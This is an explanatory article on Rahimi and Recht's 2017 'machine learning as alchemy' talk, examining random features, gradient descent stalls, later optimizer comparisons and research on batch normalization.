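# Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht's 2017 talk calling machine learning alchemy

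## What was the award for, and what did Rahimi say in accepting it?

In December 2017 the computer scientists Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won the test-of-time award of NIPS, the machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS, for a paper from the conference's 2007 meeting. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi told the story of the paper and complained about the field. He said machine learning had become alchemy, a practice that yields useful results by trial and error without reliable knowledge of why they occur. The next day Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison "insulting", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported, and a public argument followed.

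When the paper came out, Rahimi worked at Intel Research Seattle and Recht at Caltech. By the time of the prize, Rahimi was at Google and Recht was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. A committee chooses the winning paper, and the opening slides of NIPS (2017) list only one such award that year. NeurIPS's online programme schedules the talk for twenty minutes on the morning of Tuesday 5 December, in the main hall. The meeting, in Long Beach, California, had 8,000 registered attendees. Rahimi and Recht published the written speech the same day, under the title *Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks*. On stage, Rahimi departed from that text in places.

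A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means setting the weights so that the model's outputs on known examples come close to the right answers, and the loss measures how far off they are. In a deep network, the formula is a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss of a deep network can have many low points, so it is hard to predict where the steps will end. The 2007 paper is about an older family of models, kernel machines, whose training problem has one best answer that a computer can reliably find.

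### The prize-winning method

A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how alike two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$, which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and sinks towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel machine trained on $N$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ predicts with a weighted sum over all of them:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

Training a kernel machine in the standard way requires a table of the similarity between every pair of examples. For kernel ridge regression, a common variety, this means storing about $N^2$ numbers and performing about $N^3$ operations for $N$ examples, according to Rudi and Rosasco's *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2016). With half a million examples, the table has 250 billion entries. Rahimi and Recht wrote in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* that a support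 vector machine (SVM), the best-known kernel machine, might take days to train on a data set of that size, even on the most powerful workstation.

Their way round this starts from a classical theorem of Salomon Bochner. If a kernel depends only on the difference $x-y$, and equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, then it is an average of cosines:

$$k(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\cos(\omega\cdot(x-y))\right]$$

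Here $\omega$ is a random vector of frequencies whose distribution depends on the kernel; for the Gaussian kernel it is itself Gaussian. One can estimate an average from a sample. So draw $D$ frequencies at random, along with $D$ random offsets $b_j$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and define

$$z_j(x)=\sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

These are the random features. By the textbook formula for a product of cosines, $z_j(x)\,z_j(y)$ equals $\cos(\omega_j\cdot(x-y))$ plus a second cosine that contains $2b_j$ and averages out to zero. The mean of the $D$ products is therefore an estimate of the kernel:

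$$k(x,y)\approx\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} z_j(x)\,z_j(y)$$

Put this into the kernel machine's formula, change the order of the two sums, and the result is

$$f(x)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j\,z_j(x),\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,z_j(x_i)$$

The $D$ weights have replaced the $N$ training examples. In practice, one can skip computing the $c_i$, pass every example through the $D$ cosines, and fit the $w_j$ directly by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which requires solving one system of $D$ linear equations.

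With half a million examples and 500 features, the table shrinks from 250 billion entries to 250 million. Prediction gets cheaper as well, because a new input goes through $D$ cosines and no longer through $N$ comparisons. (For an input with $d$ coordinates the paper gives the cost of a prediction as of order $D+d$. That looks too low for cosines computed directly, which take about $D\times d$ multiplications, against $N\times d$ for the kernel sum. The saving is then a factor of $N/D$, which is still large.)

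Getting the error down to 0.01 takes a $D$ on the order of ten thousand. Each product is a noisy estimate of $k(x,y)$, and the error of an average of $D$ independent estimates shrinks like $1/\sqrt{D}$, so halving the error takes four times as many features. For two inputs whose true Gaussian kernel value is 0.5, a single product has a standard deviation of about 0.88. The typical error is then 0.09 with 100 features, 0.04 with 400, and 0.009 with 10,000.

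A guarantee costs more than a typical error does. For a version of the method that pairs each cosine with a sine, Rahimi and Recht used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\text{error}|\ge\varepsilon\,\right]\le 2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the accepted chance of failure is 5%, $D$ is about 74,000, and this covers only one pair of inputs. The paper's second bound covers every pair in a region at once, but requires $D$ to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates as well.

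### A few hundred features were enough

By this arithmetic, the method should have been of little use with a few hundred features. But Rahimi confessed in the speech that a few hundred were enough in the experiments, and that the approximation sometimes had a lower test error than the kernel machine it replaced. The results that he and Recht published in 2007 show this pattern and an exception to it. The test errors are relative errors for the first two data sets, where the task is to predict a number, and the share of wrong classifications for the other two.

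| Data set | Examples | Random features ($D$) | Error, random features | Error, exact SVM | Training time, random features / exact SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 11% | 20 s / 31 s |
| Census | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 9% | 36 s / 13 min |
| Adult | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.1% | 9 s / 7 min |
| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% | 71 min / 44 h |

The two large wins deserve some caution. The random features were used with ridge regression, while the competitors were SVMs, which minimize a different loss, so the results don't quite compare an exact SVM with its own approximation. Rahimi and Recht also reran only some of the rival programs, and they don't list the exact SVMs for CPU and Census among them. They did rerun the Core Vector Machine, a fast approximate SVM, and the random features beat its errors of 5.5% and 8.8% on those data sets. On Forest Cover,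 5,000 cosines had five times the error of the exact SVM. They attribute this to the smoothness of cosines, which suits interpolation, whereas good performance on Forest Cover depends on memorizing local detail. A second kind of random feature in the same paper, which assigns inputs to cells in randomly placed grids, matched the exact SVM there at 2.2%.

So the method was good, but the official explanation for why was wrong, or at least incomplete. Rahimi and Recht already had an accepted paper and a fast algorithm, but in Rahimi's telling they kept going because of the "rigor police", a name for the people at NIPS in those years who would go after a weak argument. In Synced's conference report, *NIPS* (2017), Rahimi recalls them as reviewers of papers. With such critics in mind, he and Recht returned to the mismatch, which led to two more papers.

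Both date from 2008. One, *Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases*, deals, as its title indicates, with approximating functions, where the first paper had approximated kernels. The other, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, gave the speech its written title. It drops the requirement that the random functions imitate any chosen kernel. Take any bounded function with adjustable parameters, draw the parameters at random $D$ times, and fit only the weights of the sum. Rahimi and Recht then proved that, with high probability,

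$$\text{test loss}-\text{best test loss in the class}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

The class consists of all weighted mixtures of the random functions in which no function's weight exceeds a fixed multiple of the probability of drawing it. The first term comes from having only $N$ examples, and the second from having only $D$ random functions.

This changes what counts as success. A method meant to copy a kernel machine should not outperform it, but a method meant to find a good predictor among mixtures of random functions can, because the kernel machine is then just another competitor. The experiments in the second paper support this with functions much cruder than cosines, which test whether a single coordinate of the input exceeds a random threshold. Rahimi and Recht compared these with Adaboost, which carefully picks such tests one at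 a time. On three classification problems, the random version needed many more tests to come close to Adaboost's accuracy, but it was between ten and a thousand times faster for a given error rate. A heading in Carnegie Mellon University's lecture slides *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks* (2021) sums up the point: "We don't really need a kernel".

The theorem does not predict that a few hundred functions will be enough, though, because its second term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{D}$, which for $D=500$ is about 0.045 before multiplying by the constant. It also does not show that the class contains good predictors for real problems. The most reliable way to find that out, according to the paper, is to "conduct experiments with real data".

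Rudi and Rosasco later gave a sharper explanation, also based on kernel theory. They proved that for ridge regression on $N$ examples, using on the order of $\sqrt{N}\log N$ random features gives the same order of prediction error as the exact kernel method, whereas the 2008 bound required order $N$. Roughly, a finite, noisy sample already leaves a worst-case error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and past a certain point, approximating the kernel more closely doesn't lower it. For the 32,000 examples in the Adult data set, $\sqrt{N}\log N$ is about 1,900, up to a constant, which is much closer to 500 than the tens of thousands required by the earlier bound. The result explains why random features matched the kernel machine, but not why they beat it. Rudi and Rosasco's paper happened to have its own talk at NIPS on the afternoon of Rahimi's speech.

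The idea also had precursors. *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), a bibliography by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, lists a 1994 paper by Yoh-Han Pao and two colleagues as highly similar, "if not in fact formally identical". The episode still serves as the speech's model of good practice, because Rahimi and Recht kept working on their explanation when it did not fit the numbers, even though they already had a winning method.

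### From electricity to alchemy

Rahimi then turned to the state of the field in 2017. People in it had taken to calling machine learning the new electricity, but he said instead that "machine learning has become alchemy".

Rahimi began by saying that alchemy worked. Its practitioners gave the world metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, which Synced compares to what machine learning could do by then, such as beating human players at Go and recognizing speech. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and their theories did not survive. For modern physics and chemistry to arrive, scientists had to abandon most of what alchemists had believed about matter over some two thousand years, though the glass-making still worked. The point of the comparison is that a technique can succeed for centuries while the accepted explanation of why it works is false,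 so success is poor evidence for the explanation. This is a narrower claim than the insult that some people heard.

Rahimi then turned to the stakes. "If you are building photo sharing systems, alchemy is OK," Synced quotes him as saying on stage, but he said the field had moved beyond those. The examples in the written text are health care and people's participation in civil debate; on stage he spoke of systems that "mediate our civic dialogue" and added that "we influence elections". He said he wanted to live in a society whose systems rest on verifiable, rigorous knowledge. He also said he missed the rigor police, aggravating as they had been, and wished them back.

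Rahimi's objection to alchemy depends mostly on the stakes. He accepted it for photo sharing, but not where a failure that nobody can explain does serious harm. He did not describe any such failure in health care or politics. His examples were technical and came from the daily work of deep learning: a small two-layer network on which gradient descent stalls, and batch normalization, a popular aid to training whose standard explanation he thought empty.

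### What the authors asked for

The speech ends with requests that are modest compared with its rhetoric. Researchers run many experiments to win on a benchmark or in a competition and few to find out why something puzzling happens, and Rahimi first asked for more of the second kind and fewer of the first. He also asked for simple theorems, short results that each explain one phenomenon. *NeurIPS 2017 Summary and Highlights* (2017), an attendee's account, quotes his line that simple experiments and simple theorems "are the building blocks that help us understand complicated systems".

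Nearly all large-scale training relies on variants of gradient descent, and Rahimi and Recht also asked the field to develop equally mature solvers for very large linear systems. This request seems to come from their own method, which had turned learning into a linear system. Anyone able to solve such systems at scale could try models that gradient descent handles badly. But six days after the talk, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht pointed out that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent can fit them, so a faster optimizer may well give worse test results on those same networks.

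Most of the addendum is about what Rahimi and Recht had meant by rigor. Many listeners had taken the talk as a plea for more mathematics. Rahimi and Recht replied that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and that they had said "experiments" repeatedly in the talk and "theorem" hardly at all. Their model was the experimental physicist, who runs controlled experiments to demystify complicated systems. They thought empiricism in machine learning had instead come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work, and they called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort".

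Abel (2017), in *NIPS 2017 Notes*, written the day after the conference closed and before the addendum appeared, already read the speech as a call for rigor and "not necessarily" for theory, so the addendum's distinction between the two was not only a response to criticism. The confusion is still easy to understand, because the one episode Rahimi presents as exemplary in the speech is about two researchers who proved theorems because they worried about what exacting critics would say.

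Rahimi and Recht also denied that they wanted the field to slow down. They were asking for "more effort in justification, not less invention". They said they had meant the word alchemy "not as a pejorative", only as the name of a method that produces practical results. That is harder to accept in full, because the speech had paired the word with the hope of making gold and had called the practice unfit for health care. According to the addendum, such words were meant to give people something to say in meetings with collaborators, bosses and funding agencies.

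In their addendum to the talk, Rahimi and Recht gave up on the phrase "rigor police", writing, "Oh boy did that terminology backfire." They had meant an inner voice that holds one's own arguments to a higher standard. To test their confidence in an argument, they imagined presenting it to the colleagues they had named in the talk (Nati, Shai, Ofer and Manfred in the addendum). They did not want to create a force of "uniformed vigilante theorists". But on stage Rahimi had spoken of real reviewers and said he wanted them back.

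## Does gradient descent fail in the way the talk said?

Gradient descent does stall on the small network Rahimi showed. But theory had already explained that kind of stall by 2017, and the code he and Recht later published to reproduce it doesn't seem to create the problem it describes.

The network has two layers and no nonlinear function between them. Its inputs $x$ are random Gaussian vectors, the right answer for each is $y=Ax$ with a fixed matrix $A$, and the network predicts $W_1W_2x$. The average loss works out as

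$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W_1W_2x-Ax\|^2=\|W_1W_2-A\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of $W_1W_2-A$. Training therefore amounts to factorizing $A$ into two matrices, and the loss can reach exactly zero.

The difficulty is supposed to come from $A$'s condition number, which was $10^{20}$ in the talk. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

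Rahimi's chart plotted the loss against the number of training steps. The notebook that he and Recht published with their addendum, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, contains a version of the experiment with six inputs, six hidden units and ten outputs. It runs gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that scales each weight's step separately, for 3,000 steps at each of four step sizes. The loss falls by a few orders of magnitude but does not reach zero.

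Rahimi ruled out two explanations. The first is that the weights have settled in a bad local minimum, where every small move raises the loss. But every local minimum in this network has a loss of zero. The second is a statistical noise floor, meaning that 1,000 examples contain too little information to do better. But minimizing the average loss directly, without sampling, gives similar curves.

He then showed a method that doesn't stall, which he called Levenberg-Marquardt. If the weights change by $\delta W_1$ and $\delta W_2$, the prediction changes by

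$$\delta W_1\,W_2x+W_1\,\delta W_2\,x+\delta W_1\,\delta W_2\,x$$

The method drops the last term, which is tiny when the changes are small. The rest is linear in the changes, so ordinary least squares can find the ones that best cancel the current error. The notebook then applies 5% or 20% of those changes. This is strictly the Gauss-Newton method, because the code leaves out the damping term that Levenberg-Marquardt adds. Near a solution, applying 20% of the changes cuts every part of the error by about a fifth, whether it belongs to a large or a small singular value. The loss shrinks to 64% of its value at each step, and a hundred steps reduce it by a factor of more than $10^{19}$. Each step requires solving a least-squares problem with one unknown per weight, which means 96 unknowns here and billions in a large language model.

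### Why the loss slows to a crawl

The mechanism already appears with one weight per layer. Let the loss be $(uv-a)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the weights and $a$ plays the part of one singular value. With a small step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error $uv-a$ by about

$$1-2\eta\,(u^2+v^2)$$

Learning is fast while the weights are large. But if $a$ is close to zero, the weights have to shrink to reach the answer, and learning slows as they do. Starting from $u=v=1$ with $a=0$, the loss is very nearly $1/(1+4t)^2$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. At a step size of 0.1, the loss is about $6\times10^{-6}$ after a thousand steps, and ten times as many steps reduce it only a hundredfold. Reaching $10^{-14}$ would take 25 million steps. If $a$ is 0.5 instead, a hundred steps bring the loss below $10^{-18}$.

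If $a$ is small but not zero, the weights eventually come close to $u=v=\sqrt a$, and each step then multiplies the error by $1-4\eta a$. A larger step size would help, but above $\eta=1/(2a_{\max})$, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, the error in that singular value's direction grows at every step. At half that limit, each step multiplies the error in the slowest direction by $1-1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number, so it takes $\kappa$ steps to cut the error to about a third. With $\kappa=10^{20}$ and a million steps per second, that would take three million years.

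How badly the network stalls depends on the initial weights as well as on $A$. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $u^2-v^2$ nearly constant. If the weights start unequal, at $u=1$ and $v=0.5$, the larger one therefore cannot shrink to zero, and the loss for $a=0$ falls below $10^{-13}$ in about a hundred steps.

### What theory already explained

All of this was already understood in 2017. *A Toy Model*, Grosse's lecture notes for a 2021 course, derives the standard result for a bowl-shaped loss. The largest curvature limits the step size, the smallest determines the final speed, and reaching an error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) restates that each step multiplies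 the error by at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ with the best fixed step size, then extends the analysis to deep linear networks.

The example does add something to the simplest textbook case, because a single layer would learn the same $A$ easily. The loss $\|W-A\|_F^2$ curves equally in all directions, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 reaches the answer in one step. $A$'s small singular values become slow directions only when the network represents $W$ as a product of matrices. *The Optimization Trajectory of Two-Layer Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the exact formulas for a small, balanced start. With one layer, every singular value is learned at the same rate, while with two layers the rate is proportional to the singular value.

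That was also known. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, trace the study of these dynamics to papers from 1998 and 2013. They also found that the second layer doesn't always slow training. On a data set of gas-sensor readings, with the step size tuned for each network, extra layers slowed training slightly under the squared loss but sped it up considerably under a loss equal to the fourth power of the error.

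*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* later proved that the loss shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step if the hidden layers are wide enough and the initial weights meet two conditions. One condition is that the initial loss must be lower than that of any solution with a singular value of zero, so the distance between $W_1W_2$ and $A$ must start below $A$'s smallest singular value. This excludes the talk's example in practice, because with a condition number of $10^{20}$ the network would have to start almost exactly at the answer.

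So the example is weak evidence that researchers don't understand gradient descent. It is more useful as a warning about how they read loss curves. A curve that flattens out looks much the same whether training has finished, run out of information or slowed down, so someone who stops there may blame the data or the network for a slowdown caused by the optimizer.

### The condition number in the code

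A colleague pointed out to Rahimi and Recht that a condition number of $10^{20}$ is extreme. They replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that $10^5$ gives similar behaviour. The one-weight-per-layer example supports their reply. The table gives the loss when $u=v=1$ at the start, the step size is 0.1, and the largest singular value is taken to be 1.

| Steps | Loss if $a=10^{-20}$ | Loss if $a=10^{-5}$ |
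|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $6.9\times10^{-7}$ | $6.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10,000 | $6.2\times10^{-8}$ | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |
| 100,000 | $6.2\times10^{-10}$ | $4.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $6.2\times10^{-12}$ | $3.5\times10^{-14}$ |

The notebook's runs last 3,000 steps, and $uv$ is still about 0.0008 at the end. Both targets are so far below this that gradient descent has taken nearly the same path for each.

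The notebook is poor support for the claim, at least on a plain reading of its code. It draws a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, with ten rows and six columns, and multiplies the rows by ten factors spaced evenly from 1 to the intended condition number. For $10^5$, the factors are 1, 11,112, 22,223 and so on up to 100,000. The last nine factors differ by at most a factor of nine, and nine random rows are enough to keep all six singular values large. Raising the intended number makes $A$ bigger but hardly changes the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, which is typically in the tens.

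Spacing the scaling factors evenly on a log scale would have worked. *Issues with the normal equations*, a University of Illinois teaching notebook, reports a condition number of about 60,000 for five columns of random numbers scaled this way from 1 to $10^5$. Choosing the singular values directly and then rotating the matrix at random on both sides is safer still.

The notebook's last chart also probably came from a different setting, because with rows scaled up to $10^5$ the loss would start near $10^{14}$, and the axis limits stored with the chart only go up to about $2\times10^5$. For the Levenberg-Marquardt curve, the code squares the sum of the errors instead of summing their squares, so positive and negative errors can cancel. The curve should still fall steeply once this is corrected, because all the errors shrink at about the same rate. But Rahimi and Recht offered this as a model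 of a simple, controlled experiment, which is supposed to avoid such slips.

### Rounding errors

Rahimi also showed three cases in which tiny numerical changes had disrupted training. One came from someone he called Boris, whose training broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The other two came from the public list of reported problems with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software.

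Boris's case turned out to be a software bug and not a failure of the algorithm, as Rahimi and Recht conceded. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. At every step it multiplies the old average by a constant, usually 0.999, and adds a small share of the new value. The new rounding procedure turned 0.999 into 1, which made the share of the new value zero. The average therefore stayed at its initial value of zero, and Adam ended up dividing by zero. This can happen easily in a number format with few digits. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for instance, the nearest available values are 0.996 and 1, so 0.999 rounds to 1, while chopping off the extra digits gives 0.996, which is usable.

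Rahimi and Recht stood by the other two, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution. Computers round after every addition, so the order affects the last digits of a sum, and the difference can grow over thousands of steps. This makes results hard to reproduce. But a deep network can have many different solutions that predict about equally well, so whether this counts as a failure depends on how good the two solutions are, and the addendum doesn't give their losses.

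### Models selected to suit gradient descent

If gradient descent fails so easily, its success on real networks needs explaining. Rahimi and Recht argued that it looks like a good optimizer because researchers adjust networks to suit it and drop the designs it can't train. "Our models are simply selected to work well with backprop", they wrote. Backprop is the procedure that computes the gradients.

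This is a better argument than the two-layer network example, but it also makes that example less relevant, because researchers who discard whatever trains badly will seldom end up with a condition number near $10^{20}$. According to Zhao and colleagues, several standard components of modern networks, including batch normalization, were designed partly to control conditioning.

It also complicates any test of a new optimizer. An optimizer that reaches a lower training loss than Adam but does worse on new data may do worse only because the network was designed around Adam. Rahimi and Recht offered no experiment to show how often this happens. The problem is less serious for large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. They have less opportunity to memorize it, so a lower training loss usually means a lower loss on new text too.

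### Do better optimizers now beat Adam?

Since 2025, researchers have run many such tests on language models. The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers. The main alternatives treat the weights as a matrix, so they can adjust the size of the update along directions that combine many weights.

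Shampoo, for example, keeps running averages of how the rows of the gradient matrix $G$ vary together, and likewise the columns. It uses these two matrices, $L$ and $R$, to even out the update:

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

SOAP uses the same two matrices to find a better set of axes and runs Adam along those. Muon stores neither matrix. It takes a running average of the gradient, keeps its directions, and sets all its singular values to about 1, so that the weights move as far in directions with weak gradients as in those with strong ones. This targets the same imbalance that slows down the two-layer network. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that if Shampoo keeps no running averages, its update becomes exactly Muon's.

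Early claims of improvement over Adam were large. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), Abreu, Kakade and colleagues cite a 28% margin for Shampoo over Adam in AlgoPerf, a public competition for training algorithms, and a 50% improvement for Muon over AdamW on models of up to 16 billion parameters. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues argue that many such comparisons tuned the new method more carefully than the old one. When they tuned ten optimizers thoroughly at four model sizes, the fastest were all matrix methods, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, little of the speedup would remain at commercially important sizes.

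*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports more favourable results. Muon's advantage was equivalent to training on 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models train on), and SOAP's to 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. These advantages stayed roughly constant as training went on longer, whereas the decline that Wen and colleagues saw came with larger models. Optimizers that don't rely on matrix structure can also do well. In the 2026 experiments, ADANA began behind Muon but caught up in long runs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers* (2025), a comparison of 11 methods, AdEMAMix and MARS beat both Muon and SOAP in one setup with larger models.

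The largest of these tests is by Khona and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, who trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. The gap widened with the batch size, the amount of text that a model processes before each update. Muon and SOAP still trained well at up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW deteriorated. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno and colleagues, 2025) had also found that Muon wastes less data than AdamW at large batch sizes. Large batches may partly explain why NVIDIA's results look better for Muon than the 1.1 times speedup that Wen and colleagues found. Tuning may be another reason, since Khona and colleagues mostly used a rule to carry settings over from one optimizer to another instead of searching for the best settings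 for each.

Their scores on practical tests are more mixed than the losses. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with twice AdamW's batch size raised the average on coding problems from 59.0 to 63.5, but the average on mathematics fell from 84.0 to 80.8. They also found that one type of layer trained better with AdamW than with Muon. Both findings are compatible with Rahimi and Recht's remarks about optimizers and models adapting to each other, although the differences in the benchmark averages come from a single pair of runs and could be due to chance.

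Muon's extra computation slows training only slightly. NVIDIA found that training with Muon was about 2% slower per step than with AdamW on Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, and about 4% slower on a smaller model.

To find out how much faster training could get, Abreu and colleagues applied the full Gauss-Newton method, essentially the one from Rahimi's chart, to language models of up to 150 million parameters. With very large batches, it reached a target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP needed 292 and Muon needed about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. A version that ignored interactions between layers needed 78, so most of the gain doesn't depend on them. But each of these steps contains a long inner calculation, for which Abreu and colleagues used Muon, and their implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, the method also did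 no better than SOAP. Rahimi and Recht had asked the field to develop a fast way of solving that inner problem, which is a very large linear system.

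## Was batch normalization really not understood?

Researchers understood batch normalization better in 2017 than the talk suggested, but they had little evidence for their usual explanation, that it reduces internal covariate shift. Rahimi asked what this shift is, whether batch normalization reduces it, and why reducing it would speed up training. Only the second question now has a fairly clear answer, which is that batch normalization often doesn't reduce the shift.

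### The method and its official explanation

Batch normalization takes the values that one unit (one of the weighted sums in a layer) produces across a batch of training examples and puts them on a standard scale. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 4 and 10 for four examples. The mean is 5, and subtracting it leaves −3, −1, −1 and 5. The average of their squares is 9, so the standard deviation is 3, and dividing by it gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The network then multiplies these values by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$, which it learns along with its other weights:

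$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Setting $\gamma=3$ and $\beta=5$ recovers the original four numbers, so training can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. After training, the network uses fixed averages for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because a prediction shouldn't depend on which other examples are in the batch.

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method at Google in their 2015 paper *Batch Normalization*. When training updates the weights in a network's earlier layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes, which they called internal covariate shift. They argued that this shift slows training because the later layers have to keep readjusting, and that fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs would reduce the problem.

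Batch normalization worked well in practice. Google's image-recognition network Inception took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, and 13.3 million with batch normalization added. The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from a third version, which needed 2.1 million, but Ioffe and Szegedy had also raised that version's step size fivefold and made several other changes. Batch normalization was still partly responsible for the improvement, because without it the network's weights grew uncontrollably at the larger step size.

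The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and charted the inputs to one "typical" unit in its last hidden layer. With batch normalization, the distribution of these inputs changed less during training. They did not test whether the steadier inputs caused the faster learning.

### The sentence Rahimi left out

Rahimi ended his three questions by saying that "we know almost nothing" about batch normalization. The written text includes a sentence just before this acknowledging that the method works amazingly well, but Rahimi left it out on stage. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht blamed "stage panic" for the omission. They worried that the whole passage might sound dismissive without the sentence. Leaving it out also damaged the argument, because alchemy in the talk's sense does work. Listeners who didn't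 hear the praise could easily mistake an attack on the explanation for an attack on the method.

### The MIT experiments

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested the official explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They cite the talk and thank Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

They used two networks. The first was a VGG network, a standard image-recognition design, trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. It reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalization and 80% without. The second was a 25-layer linear network with the same task as Rahimi's two-layer example.

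In the first experiment, they added random noise to the VGG network's values immediately after each batch normalization. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every training step, so the distribution of each layer's inputs kept changing. If batch normalization helped by keeping inputs steady, this should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without it, even though its inputs were less stable than in either of those networks. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

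The second experiment measured the shift itself. Let $G_i$ be the gradient for layer $i$, which tells the layer how to change its weights. Now update all the earlier layers and compute the gradient for layer $i$ again, on the same batch, to get $G_i'$. Santurkar and colleagues defined the shift as

$$\|G_i-G_i'\|$$

The shift is how much updating the earlier layers changes the gradient for layer $i$. In the VGG network, the shift was similar or larger with batch normalization. In the linear network, there was almost no shift without batch normalization, but with it the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated. Both networks still trained much better with batch normalization.

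Ioffe and Szegedy never committed to this definition, so one could reject it. But Santurkar and colleagues also compared the distributions of layer inputs in the VGG network with and without batch normalization, as the 2015 paper had done for one unit, and found only a marginal difference in stability. Neither measure clearly shows the promised reduction in internal covariate shift. Rahimi's third question is therefore much less relevant, since the noisy network trained quickly without that reduction.

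### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes larger steps safe. A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights, so a large step can make the loss worse if the slope changes sharply nearby. They found that with batch normalization the gradient changed far less along the direction of the step, by close to two orders of magnitude early in training. Dividing by other measures of size instead of the standard deviation worked about as well, even though it left the input distributions less stable than they were without normalization.

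They supported this with theorems. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of $m$ examples, $\hat y$ the normalized outputs, and $\hat g$ the gradient once batch normalization is in place. Then

$$\|\hat g\|^2\le\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2-\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2-\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat y_i\Big)^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all the outputs by the same amount or scale them by the same factor, which normalization would undo. The factor in front tightens the bound only if $\gamma$ is smaller than $\sigma$, and otherwise loosens it. Santurkar and colleagues report that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice.

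The theorems cover a single batch normalization layer after a single linear layer, at one moment in training, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ held constant. For the weights themselves, they bound only the worst case over possible inputs. They don't prove that a whole network trains faster, or that the loss surface is smoother along the path training takes.

One of the supporting results, that batch normalization brings the nearest solution closer to the starting weights, is false. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, give a counterexample with one unit and three training examples. The unit starts at its best weights, $(1,3)$, so without batch normalization the distance to the nearest solution is zero. With it, the solutions are the positive multiples of $(5,3)$, and the nearest is at a distance of about 2. Their title suggests that batch normalization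 never improves the starting point, but the counterexample shows only that it doesn't always do so.

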